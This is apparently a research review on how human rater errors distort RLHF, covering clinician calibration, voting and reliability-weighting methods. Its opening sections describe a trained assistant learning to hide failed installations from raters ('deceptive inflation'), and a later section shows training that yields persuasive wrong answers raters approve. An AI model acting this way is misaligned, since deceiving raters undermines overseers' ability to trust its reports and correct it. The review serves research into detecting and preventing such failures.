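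Over many installations, an assistant that hides its errors appears to earn an average of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 5.4 points. One that reports them appears to earn 3.5, which is its true average. Hiding errors really earns only 3.0, but RLHF will train the assistant to do it because it appears to earn more. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the AI makes raters overestimate its work.

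Slight suspicion from the rater does not remove the incentive to hide errors. In the example, hiding errors remains advantageous unless the rater thinks there is more than an 83% chance that a failure was hidden when the log shows one success message. The general threshold is 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding a failure. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated assistants, the assistants' behavior switched at exactly the predicted threshold.

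The rater's 20% estimate may have been accurate before training, when the assistant rarely hid anything. After training, the assistant always tries the second installation and hides any failure, so every log with one success message is missing a failure. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew the AI's current behavior would give feedback that is correct on average, but real raters would have to learn that the behavior had changed.

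Missing evidence can also make raters underestimate the AI's work. Suppose a program prints nothing when it installs successfully, and a suspicious rater assumes that the assistant did not install it. The assistant may learn to produce a long log as proof, even though the rater would rather not read one. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They proved that if what happens fully determines what the rater sees, and the behavior that looks best to the rater is not actually the best, the trained AI must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

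### When feedback cannot reveal the true reward

A developer who knew what raters believed might be able to work backwards from their choices to the true scores. Lang and colleagues proved that the choices then determine the true scores, apart from a constant added to all of them, unless some other change to the rewards would alter the true scores but leave every apparent score the same. No amount of data could reveal such a change, because raters' choices depend only on the apparent scores.

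The installation example allows such a change. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant used ordinary logging and a 10% chance that it suppressed errors. An apparent score of 11 is consistent with true scores of 11 for both, but also with 10 for ordinary logging and 20 for suppression, since 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11. If the developer's method happened to infer 10 and 20, suppressing errors would appear to average 7.5 points and ordinary logging only 3.

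Lang and colleagues tested a method that takes raters' beliefs into account on four versions of their examples, using simulated raters with known beliefs. Standard RLHF failed to find the best behavior in all four. The new method found it in three, although one of those successes was luck, because the feedback did not fully determine the reward. Lang and colleagues also proved that when the feedback does determine the reward, a small mistake about raters' beliefs causes only a small error in the recovered scores.

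Nobody can list a rater's beliefs about every possible course of events, which is the main practical obstacle. Lang and Forré therefore model the rater's beliefs about a few features of the AI's work. This approach also covers missing knowledge, since a rater can see an entire program and still be wrong about whether it has a certain feature.

In one example, a rater scores programs that may be simple or valid, or may contain a syntax error or a vulnerability. If the rater never notices a vulnerability, the scores contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, so a reward that favors vulnerabilities fits the scores as well as one that penalizes them.

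A developer can correct for a vulnerability the rater never notices, but only if the rater recognizes the same kind of vulnerability in another program. Suppose the rater gives 3 points to a valid program after missing its vulnerability, and −7 to a similar program after noticing one. A developer who knows what the rater noticed can infer that validity is worth 3 points and a vulnerability −10, so the first program should have received −7.

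More generally, the developer can recover the true reward if they know what the rater believed and can build every real combination of features by adding and subtracting combinations that the rater believed were present. Lang and Forré show that a more flexible model of those beliefs can replace the exact one if it can represent everything the exact one can. They suggest building it from the internal representations of large AI models, but do not test this.

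### Evidence that beliefs change feedback

Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether people's feedback depends on what they believe about the AI's surroundings. Their 211 participants, mostly university students, helped plan routes for a cartoon elf crossing a grid with dangerous holes. Half of them, chosen at random, read that the ground was stable, and the rest read that it was slippery near the edges. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw the elf travel.

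Participants who believed the edges were slippery favored routes that avoided them. The change in belief shifted feedback by 0.59 standard deviations when the pictures showed grass and by 0.33 when they showed ice. The instructions also had an effect that the measured beliefs did not explain, so some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted.

Unsurprisingly, participants avoided an edge after reading that it was slippery. The effect was similar whether they chose between two routes, corrected a route or placed obstacles to stop the elf, so changing the format of feedback is unlikely to remove the problem. If the ground was actually stable, a reward model built on the assumption that participants knew this would wrongly treat their long detours as a preference.

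Raters can also be wrong about what the AI can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a rater who prefers it may be training a car that will drive off the cliff.

Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should judge actions by what the AI will be able to do after training, instead of assuming perfect skill. Suppose a risky choice either gains or loses 10 points, while the safe choice gives 0. A rater who expects the trained AI to succeed 80% of the time values the risky choice at 6 points. If the AI actually succeeds only 30% of the time, that choice loses 4 points on average.

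They also proved that, in a simple case with noiseless preferences, if the rater's estimate of one action's value is wrong by δ, the trained AI loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight the AI gives to each step's reward relative to the step before. With γ at 0.9, the loss could be up to ten times the rater's mistake. In a study with people, Dandekar and colleagues changed participants' preferences by changing their beliefs about the AI's abilities. An accurate description of those abilities could therefore be an easy addition to raters' instructions.

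### Do clinicians know when they are wrong?

Gaps in raters' knowledge would be less of a problem for developers if raters could notice them, because they could then skip those comparisons or mark them as uncertain. Calibration is the match between a person's confidence and accuracy. It depends on whether the person is too confident on average and whether they are more confident when right than when wrong.

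*Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (Helm, Baroz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 medical students, 31 dermatology residents and 24 specialists. For each of 50 photographs of skin conditions, participants picked one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 33% (a guess) to 100%. In the table, overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers. The last column is calculated from a correlation in the paper. It covers pairs of one right and one wrong answer that a participant gave with different confidence, and shows the share of pairs in which the right answer had the higher confidence.

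| Group | Overconfidence | More confident in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 14.8 points | 54% |
| Residents | 5.5 points | 62% |
| Specialists | 6.3 points | 68% |

Students' confidence was barely better than a coin toss at separating their right answers from their wrong ones, and that small advantage could be due to chance. Specialists' confidence was more informative but still far from reliable. There were only 14 students, and none had completed formal dermatology training, so more advanced students might do better.

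Internal medicine residents also had some sense of when they were right. In an experiment by Staal and colleagues, residents were more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones, by 0.89 standard deviations.

Experience does not prevent overconfidence on very hard cases. In 2013, Meyer, Payne and colleagues asked physicians to diagnose written cases and rate their confidence. AHRQ PSNet's *Physicians' diagnostic accuracy, confidence, and resource requests* (2014) reports that the physicians generally overestimated their ability on both straightforward and complex cases. In Harvard RMF's *Bold and Wrong*, Meyer says the physicians got only about 5% of the very hard cases right but still rated their confidence at about 6 out of 10.

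Confidence also changed little between cases in *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*. On one case, 70% of participants answered correctly, and average confidence was 7.2 out of 10. On another, only 35% answered correctly, but average confidence was still 6.3. A developer who used low confidence to find difficult items could easily have missed the second case.

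### Weighting labels by confidence

Developers could give more weight in training to choices that raters are confident in. This should help when raters know they are guessing, for example between two answers about an unfamiliar drug. It will help less when a rater holds a misconception or does not realize that evidence is missing.

Simple confidence weighting, in which each vote counts in proportion to the rater's confidence, can overturn a narrow majority that is wrong but not a large one. Suppose 65% of raters choose the worse of two answers, with an average confidence of 60 out of 100. The better answer wins only if the other 35% have an average confidence above 60 × 65/35, or about 111, which is impossible. If 55% choose the worse answer with the same average confidence, the others need an average of only 74.

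A steeper rule weights each choice by the log-odds of being correct, log(c/(1 − c)), where c is the rater's stated probability of being right. A rater who is 90% sure counts 5.4 times as much as one who is 60% sure. This is the ideal weight for independent raters whose stated probabilities are accurate. If those probabilities are inaccurate, the rule gives a few overconfident raters a lot of influence.

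The clinical results suggest that confidence is more useful from specialists than from beginners, who probably need the help more, but they do not directly test either weighting rule. A weighted vote depends on whether the people who are right about an item are more confident than the people who are wrong about it. Helm and colleagues compared each person's confidence across different cases. A developer could ask raters for their confidence on a set of pairs with expert reference labels, then weight choices by the accuracy raters achieved at each level of confidence.

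### Warning people about bias

The most general way to correct a rater would be to teach them about biases in thinking. One version is training in cognitive forcing strategies, which are rules for interrupting a first impression, such as looking for a second problem after finding one. Sherbino and colleagues tested this training in a controlled trial published in 2014. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, the training did not reduce medical students' errors on computer-based cases.

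Other results are more encouraging. The same review describes a randomized trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals made fewer mistakes on written cases about bipolar disorder in children after learning about cognitive errors and how to avoid them. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites a study by Chew and colleagues. In that study, which was not a full randomized trial, final-year students who had learned about biases did better than a comparison group on cases with built-in biases.

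The test cases in both successful studies contained the kinds of trap that the training covered, which may have made the training look more useful than it would be in ordinary work. *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* concludes that such courses can make doctors more aware of bias but have largely failed to improve their performance.

A warning about bias is easy to add to the instructions for AI raters, but this evidence gives little reason to rely on it. It cannot help raters work out which of two drug doses is correct. A warning about a specific cue, such as an instruction not to reward confident wording, may work better because it gives raters something definite to check.

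### Asking people to think again

In deliberate reflection, people go back over a case and list the findings for and against each possible diagnosis. This improved residents' diagnoses in Mamede's 2010 experiment on recently seen diseases. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*, a systematic review, reports odds ratios of 2.31 for first-year residents and 2.03 for second-year residents, apparently from that experiment. The published intervals are symmetric around the estimates, which is unusual for odds ratios, so these figures are probably average scores out of 4. If so, first-year residents improved from 2.03 to 2.31 and second-year residents from 1.55 to 2.03.

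*Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* (Bass, Geddes and colleagues, 2013) reports a much larger improvement. Nine kidney specialists and six residents diagnosed ten cases from brief opening details, then analyzed their first diagnosis and gave a final one. Specialists' accuracy rose from 31.1% to 65.6%, and residents' from 40.0% to 70.0%. Of the revisions that changed whether a diagnosis was correct, 96% replaced a wrong diagnosis with the right one.

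But participants also received the rest of the case information before their final diagnosis, and no group received that information without instructions to analyze it, so the improvement may come mostly from the extra evidence.

*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* reports that reflection did not improve students' diagnostic accuracy. The students changed right answers to wrong ones about as often as they corrected mistakes, and the researchers suggest that students may not know when they are wrong. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* also describes an experiment on dengue fever in which reflection did not always correct residents' errors.

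Reflection seems to work best when people have the relevant knowledge but have not used it. Asking raters to list the evidence for each answer could therefore help a doctor who rates medical answers too quickly. A crowd worker without medical knowledge would spend more time listing evidence and might only replace some mistakes with others.

### Teaching what separates similar cases

The *‘Immunising’ physicians* experiment tested teaching about specific diseases. Ninety-one second-year residents in Brazil spent two hours on written cases of either jaundice or chronic diarrhea. For each possible diagnosis in a case, they listed findings that supported it, findings that contradicted it, and expected findings that were missing. They then picked out the findings that best separated similar diseases and compared their answers with experts' answers.

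A week later, each resident read a case of either hepatitis, which causes jaundice, or inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhea. They then diagnosed six new cases, three with jaundice and three with diarrhea. None of the six patients had the disease the resident had just read about, but three of the cases resembled it.

The published comparison groups residents by whether their training matched the disease they had just read about. Every resident had studied one of the two sets, so the same averages also show the effect of having studied the diseases in each test case:

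| Test cases | Had studied these diseases | Had studied the other set |
|---|---|---|
| Resembled the case just read | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Did not resemble it | 0.41 | 0.36 |

On cases that resembled the one they had just read, residents who had studied those diseases had an average accuracy 0.16 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27). They also gave the misleading diagnosis half as often, in an average of 0.30 of the three cases instead of 0.60. On the other cases, their accuracy was only 0.05 higher, which could be due to chance.

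All the residents practiced the same method of reflection, so more careful thinking in general does not explain why they did better on the diseases they had studied. The result supports the view that specific knowledge protects people from a misleading first impression. But the test used written cases and came only one week later, and even the trained residents were wrong more than half the time.

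A similar exercise for AI raters would show them pairs of answers that look equally good, ask which details make one better, and then give them an expert's explanation. For medical answers, the important detail might be a drug interaction or a symptom that makes a reassuring diagnosis unsafe. This is probably the most promising way to correct errors from missing knowledge, but the Brazilian residents did not clearly improve on diseases they had not studied. A developer would need separate exercises for each subject, so the method suits specialist projects better than projects where crowd workers rate answers on all subjects.

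When raters lack evidence rather than knowledge, a developer can give them the full log, run the program for them or provide the source behind a factual claim. Complete records can be long and expensive to check, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few judgements based on full evidence with a larger number based on partial evidence. They also suggest letting raters question the AI about what it did, but that works only if the developer can get accurate answers from it.

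## Errors that raters share

Shared errors are those that several raters tend to make on the same items. When developers collect several ratings of each pair and keep the majority's choice, shared errors remain and can even become more common.

Some shared errors bias ratings in the same direction on every item of a certain kind. Raters with a low threshold for alarm, for example, lean towards the alarming answer on every question about symptoms. Other shared errors affect only a cluster of hard items, such as questions about one drug that most raters misremember. A developer can describe a consistent bias with a single number, such as the extra points that raters give to alarming answers. Errors in a cluster are harder to deal with because the developer has to find out which items are affected.

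### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose five raters judge a pair independently, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

When five raters judge an item independently, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four and five of them are right. If each rater is right 70% of the time, this is 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, or about 84%. If each is right only 35% of the time, it is 0.181 + 0.049 + 0.005, or about 24%. With 25 raters, the first figure rises to 98% and the second falls to 6%.

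Voting strengthens a shared bias in the same way. If a cautious rater chooses the alarming answer 71% of the time when the reassuring one is right, a panel of five such raters will choose the alarming answer by majority vote 85% of the time.

### How correlation reduces the number of raters

How well voting works depends on more than raters' average accuracy. In each of these three imaginary datasets, raters are right 70% of the time overall. The last three columns show how often the majority is right.

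| Dataset | Five raters | 25 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal difficulty: raters are 70% accurate on every pair | 84% | 98% | 100% |
| Some majority-wrong pairs: 30% accurate on a ninth of pairs, 75% on the rest | 81% | 89% | 89% |
| Many close calls: 60% accurate on two-thirds of pairs, 90% on the rest | 79% | 90% | 99% |

If many pairs are close calls, a large enough panel will judge nearly all pairs correctly. But if most raters choose wrongly on one pair in nine, accuracy levels off at 89%, because adding raters only makes the majority more likely to be wrong on those pairs.

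Correlation between raters measures how much more often they are right or wrong together than by chance. Two independent raters with 70% accuracy would both be right on 49% of pairs. In the dataset with majority-wrong pairs, two raters are both right on 51%, which is a correlation of about 0.1. The correlation is exactly the same in the dataset with many close calls, so it does not show on its own whether more raters would fix the errors.

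It does show how much less information the raters provide. A standard formula from survey statistics converts n correlated raters into an equivalent number of independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two of them:

effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, five raters count as about 3.6 independent raters, and adding more raters can never bring the count above ten. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the formula to 1,000 raters in groups of 200 who share working conditions. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the 1,000 raters count as about 48. The 0.1 is illustrative, because nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who rate AI answers.

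The formula describes the precision of an average. If every rater is biased in the same direction, the average is wrong by the same amount whether or not their ratings are correlated.

### When pooling clinicians' judgements helps

Pooling several people's judgments usually makes diagnosis more accurate. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) combined the independent diagnoses that physicians and trainees had given for online cases. Groups of two did better than individuals, and accuracy kept rising up to groups of nine. *The Potential of Collective Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* (Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues, 2017) found that pooling also improved medical students' decisions. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015), groups of radiologists whose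 mammogram readings were pooled caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than single radiologists.

Pooling answers can make up for a lack of expertise. In *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, a single nonexpert was right 58.6% of the time and a group of eight 68.5%, about the same as a single expert. But a group of eight was right only 59.3% of the time when the researchers pooled answers that nonexperts had given with low confidence.

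In 2016 Ralf Kurvers and colleagues found that a group tends to do better than its best member when the members are about equally accurate, and that the best member does better alone when accuracy varies more. The result was similar whether the group followed the majority or its most confident member. *Diagnoses*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the work, recommends considering doctors' accuracy when assembling groups, such as two radiologists who independently read the same mammogram. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found the same pattern for images of the lower spine.

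If three independent doctors are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. If one is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the best doctor alone, because the two weaker doctors sometimes outvote the stronger one when that doctor is correct. A developer who knows which rater is the expert may therefore do better to use that rater alone. A developer who doesn't know should pool the ratings, because the majority is right more often than the average rater.

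These results are all averages over many cases, so performance can improve overall but get worse on the cases that most clinicians get wrong. Those are the cases from which a reward model learns the wrong answer.

### Confident majorities that are wrong

*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) looked separately at cases where most people make the same error. Participants judged which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and rated their confidence. Koriat deliberately included pairs that would fool most people. He then grouped participants into imaginary teams of two and compared several ways of choosing each team's answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

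| | More accurate member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs most people got right | 82.5% | 85.9% | 79.2% |
| Pairs most people got wrong | 26.6% | 19.9% | 31.9% |

Choosing the more confident member's answer helped when most people were right and hurt when most were wrong. On the pairs that most people got wrong, a team would have done best by following its less confident member.

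Koriat's explanation is that people draw on a shared stock of facts and impressions, and feel confident when most of what comes to mind supports the same answer. Confidence therefore indicates how popular an answer is. It is usually a good guide to the truth, because most people are usually right. For example, the more confident person is more likely to be right when choosing between Oslo and Copenhagen as the capital of Norway, but more likely to be wrong when choosing between Sydney and Canberra as the capital of Australia, because the popular answer is Sydney.

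Shared errors are a problem for confidence weighting. Even raters who are usually more confident when they are right, like the dermatology specialists in the study by Helm and colleagues, could be more confident in their wrong answers on a few misleading cases.

Koriat also provides evidence that people repeat their own mistakes. In another experiment, participants judged the same kinds of line and shape twice, a week apart. Their two sets of decisions correlated at 0.63. On the pairs that fooled most people, they were right only about 25% of the time. Asking the same rater again would have done little to correct these errors.

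### Choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a way to find the right answer even when most people are wrong. Each person answers the question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The method selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large, famous city in that state. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, and they also expect most people to get it wrong. Nearly everyone therefore predicts a high share of yes votes. The actual share is lower than predicted, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

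Votes and confidence are not enough to do this. Prelec and colleagues proved it with a simplified model of two questions, in which people reason perfectly from what they know. The second question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting no | 83% | 83% |
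| Share of yes votes predicted by those voting yes | 86% | 50% |
| Share of yes votes predicted by those voting no | 71% | 25% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence are identical for both questions, so no rule that uses only these can get both right. The predictions differ, with everyone overestimating the yes vote for Philadelphia and underestimating it for Columbia.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On questions where people had also rated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

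In the medical test, 25 dermatologists with an average of 10.5 years' experience judged from photographs whether each of 80 biopsied skin lesions was benign or malignant. They also rated their confidence and estimated how other dermatologists' opinions would divide. The surprisingly popular diagnosis agreed with the biopsies better than the majority's diagnosis or either of two rules based on confidence. This is encouraging but weak evidence on its own. In simulations of studies with 50 questions and 30 people, the method's advantage over majority voting was statistically significant only 40% of the time.

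The pricing of artworks is an example of a shared bias. Art professionals assumed that most pieces were cheap, which is reasonable when a piece is unfamiliar. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The new method removed the bias by lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

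The questions about capitals favored the method because they all named the largest city in the state, a cue that misleads people in much the same way each time. The method improved most on these questions, making 48% fewer errors than majority voting. On general knowledge questions it made only 14% fewer errors, even though the researchers had chosen them so that the majority would be wrong on about half of them. The people answering them mostly predicted that others would split nearly evenly, which gave the method little information to use.

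A developer could easily add a prediction to each comparison by asking raters what share of other raters will choose answer A. This should help when a few raters recognize a wrong drug dose and know that most people will miss it. Prelec, in Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, says such errors differ from ordinary noise because some evidence is widely known and some is confined to small groups. The method finds evidence confined to small groups, but only if at least one rater has it.

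### Do clinicians and language models fail on the same cases?

Developers also use language models as raters, and a model would be a useful check on people if it made different mistakes. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose that hospitals measure whether it does before they adopt an AI tool. A clinician and a model would separately diagnose the same cases, and the hospital would count how often both were wrong.

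Amoei and colleagues illustrate the audit with invented figures for 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 8% of cases, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician is therefore wrong in 9.5% of cases overall and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71%, of cases. The actual rate of 1.5% is 2.1 times as high. The researchers suggest that a hospital might reject a tool if this ratio exceeds 1.2.

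That limit seems too strict. In the example, the model is still right in 84% of the cases that the clinician gets wrong, so it could catch many of those errors. Small audits are also imprecise. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a clinician and a model with truly independent errors would pass a 1,000-case audit only 3% of the time, and a 20,000-case audit 60% of the time.

The evidence suggests that people and language models share only some of their errors. Zöller and colleagues compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases and found that the models' errors differed more from the physicians' than from one another's. Adding a model to a human panel may therefore bring in more new information than adding a second model to the first. But models learn from text that people wrote, so they may pick up the same misconceptions. In mammography, Jiang and colleagues found that lesions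 that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

Raters can also lose their independence when one sees the other's answer. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases from a trial in which a clinician and a model both listed possible diagnoses. The model's list included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when the model answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. Developers who use a model to check raters' choices should therefore hide those choices from it.

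### Learning each rater's reliability from agreement

If some raters are better than others, a developer could give the better raters more weight. Several methods estimate which raters are better from how raters agree with each other, without using an answer key.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the Dawid-Skene method to preference data. Their method is called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, or RGPO:

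1. Record each rater's judgement of a pair as a preference for A, a preference for B or a tie.
2. Use Dawid-Skene to estimate the true preference on each pair and a confusion matrix for each rater. A rater's reliability is the average chance of reporting the true category.
3. Discard pairs that are probably ties.
4. Train with DPO on the remaining pairs, giving more weight to those on which reliable raters agree.

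In the main version, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88. If all five raters are equally reliable, a pair with a 4–1 vote gets 0.64 and one with a 3–2 vote gets 0.51.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on two datasets of real preferences, with language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. On MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs and 227 raters, an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on one benchmark was 43.7% with ordinary DPO and 46.6% with RGPO. Removing the pairs on which raters reported the least confidence, instead of using RGPO, raised the win rate to 45.2%. RGPO also improved most other results, though a few fell slightly.

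These win rates show that the method can produce better models, but not that it identified raters' errors, because there were no correct answers to compare with. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, does not record who gave each rating, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of ratings as if it were a person. RGPO still improved most results there, so some of the benefit may come from discarding ties and giving less weight to divided votes, which does not require knowing which people are reliable.

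Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, learn reliability while training the language model itself. The method works on questions with a fixed list of possible labels, so it does not directly handle preferences between two free-form answers. It assumes that a rater either reports what the model would predict or guesses at random:

P(rater gives this label) = b × (model's probability for the label) + (1 − b) / K

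Here b is the rater's expertise, between 0 and 1, and K is the number of possible labels. Suppose there are four labels and the model gives one of them a probability of 2%. A rater with expertise 0.9 would choose it about 4% of the time, and one with expertise 0.1 about 23%. If a rater often chooses labels to which the model gives a low probability, training lowers that rater's b, which reduces the effect of their labels on the model. Unlike voting, this method works even when each item has only one label.

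Ghiasvand and colleagues first tested REALM on real crowd workers' labels. On one task, workers decided whether comments on Wikipedia were personal attacks. With one label per comment, REALM was 92.4% accurate, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. The task favored REALM because the researchers had selected the 150 workers who agreed most with the correct labels and the 150 who agreed least. REALM made almost no difference on a dataset from trained raters whose quality varied little.

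Ghiasvand and colleagues also simulated three raters, in the hardest case with accuracies of 90%, 10% and 10%. The raters erred independently, so one rater's mistake on a question did not make another's more likely. In the version the researchers call systematic, each rater followed a different fixed rule for replacing the right answer with a wrong one.

Another version came closer to shared error, because all three raters favored the same wrong answer when they erred. On medical questions with the answers yes, no and maybe, that wrong answer made up about 51% of the labels and the right one 37%. REALM still scored 59% with the largest model, compared with 36% for ordinary training, so it can sometimes resist a wrong majority when one rater is highly reliable. But the simulated raters chose their wrong answers by position in the list, regardless of the question. Real misconceptions are more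 plausible than answers chosen this way, and the language model may have learned them too.

REALM's estimates are also poor when there are only two possible labels, as in a comparison between two answers. In one such test, it estimated the expertise of the rater who was 90% accurate as just 0.28.

### Why agreement rewards a shared mistake

The weakness of these methods is clearest when one expert works with four raters who share a misconception. Suppose all five judge 100 pairs of answers. All five choose the better answer in 70 pairs, but only the expert does in the other 30.

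Dawid-Skene first takes the majority's choice on every pair as its estimate of the truth. Measured against that estimate, the four raters are right 100% of the time and the expert 70%. In fact, the expert is right 100% of the time and the four raters 70%. The next round of calculation gives the four raters even more weight, so later rounds never correct the error.

RGPO would then train on the wrong choice for all 30 pairs. If the four raters were only as reliable as the expert, each of those pairs would get a weight of 0.64. The estimated reliabilities raise the weight to 0.69 because they make the only person who disagrees look unreliable.

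RGPO, like Dawid-Skene, assumes that raters' mistakes are independent. If four raters have read the same false claim on the same website, it therefore treats their ratings as four independent pieces of evidence.

A majority of inaccurate raters can cause problems even when they do not share their mistakes. Ghiasvand and colleagues applied Dawid-Skene to their simulated raters with accuracies of 90%, 10% and 10%. A model trained on the resulting labels scored 19.4% on a set of four-choice science questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. Models trained using majority voting and REALM scored 43.0% and 56.6%, respectively. The two simulated raters with 10% accuracy were unusually bad, since they also did worse than guessing.

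When four raters agree and a fifth disagrees, a developer can't tell from the votes alone whether the four are competent and the fifth careless, or the four are mistaken and the fifth is an expert. The developer needs outside information, such as expert reference labels or raters' predictions about one another.

### Could working conditions cause shared error?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters may share errors because prolonged stress changes what they prefer, regardless of what they know. People who read about abuse, violence or suicide all day might start to favor answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over answers that suggest practical steps. Raters often work for the same contractors under the same conditions, so many of them could shift in the same direction.

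Even a modest shift could affect training. Suppose stress influences 20% of judgements about distressing topics and makes each of them 15 percentage points more likely to favor the comforting answer. The share of judgements favoring that answer rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points. If raters would otherwise split evenly, 53% choose the comforting answer, which gives it a score advantage of 0.12 in the Bradley-Terry model. With β at 0.1, the trained model's odds of giving that answer over the alternative would rise by a factor of about 3.3.

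There is no direct evidence yet that this happens. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose those percentages as illustrations. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material. It is not known how many of those workers also compare AI answers, or whether strain changes their choices.

The hypothesis does make predictions that researchers could test:

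- Raters' preference for validating answers should grow with their exposure to distressing material.
- Trained models should offer this kind of validation mostly in response to distress and loneliness, and not to neutral questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on prompts about trauma.
- On distressing prompts, models affected by the bias should offer much more validation than redirection towards practical help.
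- On borderline prompts, such as those expressing suicidal thoughts, these models should offer support more often and refuse less often.

The prediction about exposure is the most informative, because it concerns the raters themselves. Testing it requires records of who rated what and when, which AI companies do not publish. After accounting for changes in topics, instructions and models, it would count against the hypothesis if preferences stayed stable over a rater's session and over months. The other predictions are easier to test, but the results would have more competing explanations. For example, a company might have made its model warm on purpose.

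For a first study, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan to give 200 prompts to three versions of Tulu 3, an open language model, saved at successive stages of training. The study would test whether their measures of validation are reliable and whether preference training changes them. It could not show that stressed raters caused any change, especially since another AI model, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for some of the training data. A controlled experiment could compare people's choices under neutral and stressful conditions, though exposing raters to distressing material would need ethical review.

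A developer could easily miss such a bias in routine checks. Developers usually test a reward model on how well it predicts choices left out of its training data. If the same stressed raters made those choices, a reward model that had learned their bias would score better than one that had not.

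## Errors caused by the AI output being judged

An AI's output can mislead a rater who would have judged correctly without it. A nurse who knows the usual dose of a drug might reject a wrong figure if it were given alone, but accept it after reading a fluent explanation of why this patient needs more. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. Researchers can test for this bias by having people judge cases with and without the AI's output, or with correct and incorrect versions of the output.

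These errors are structured because their probability and direction depend on what the AI wrote. Training changes what the AI writes, so it can also change the flip rate, even if the raters stay the same.

### Why a flip rate measured before training goes out of date

In an invented example, raters approve or reject single answers, and the developer uses the approval rate as the score. Wrong answers with obvious mistakes score 0.1, while wrong answers with a persuasive justification score 0.8. Under the formula used to derive DPO, with β at 0.35, training multiplies the odds of a persuasive wrong answer over an obviously wrong one by e², or about 7.4.

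| Kind of answer | Raters approve | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 50% | 76% |
| Wrong, with an obvious mistake | 10% | 40% | 8% |
| Wrong, with a persuasive justification | 80% | 10% | 15% |

Training improved the AI, but its remaining mistakes are harder to catch. Raters approved 24% of its wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards, because training removed most of the mistakes they could see.

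A developer who still assumed the old 24% approval rate for wrong answers would overestimate the improvement. Raters now approve 74% of all answers. Using that figure and an 80% approval rate for correct answers, the developer would calculate that about 90% of answers were correct, when the true figure is 76%. A flip rate measured once and then used in cDPO or rDPO can go out of date in the same way.

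### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

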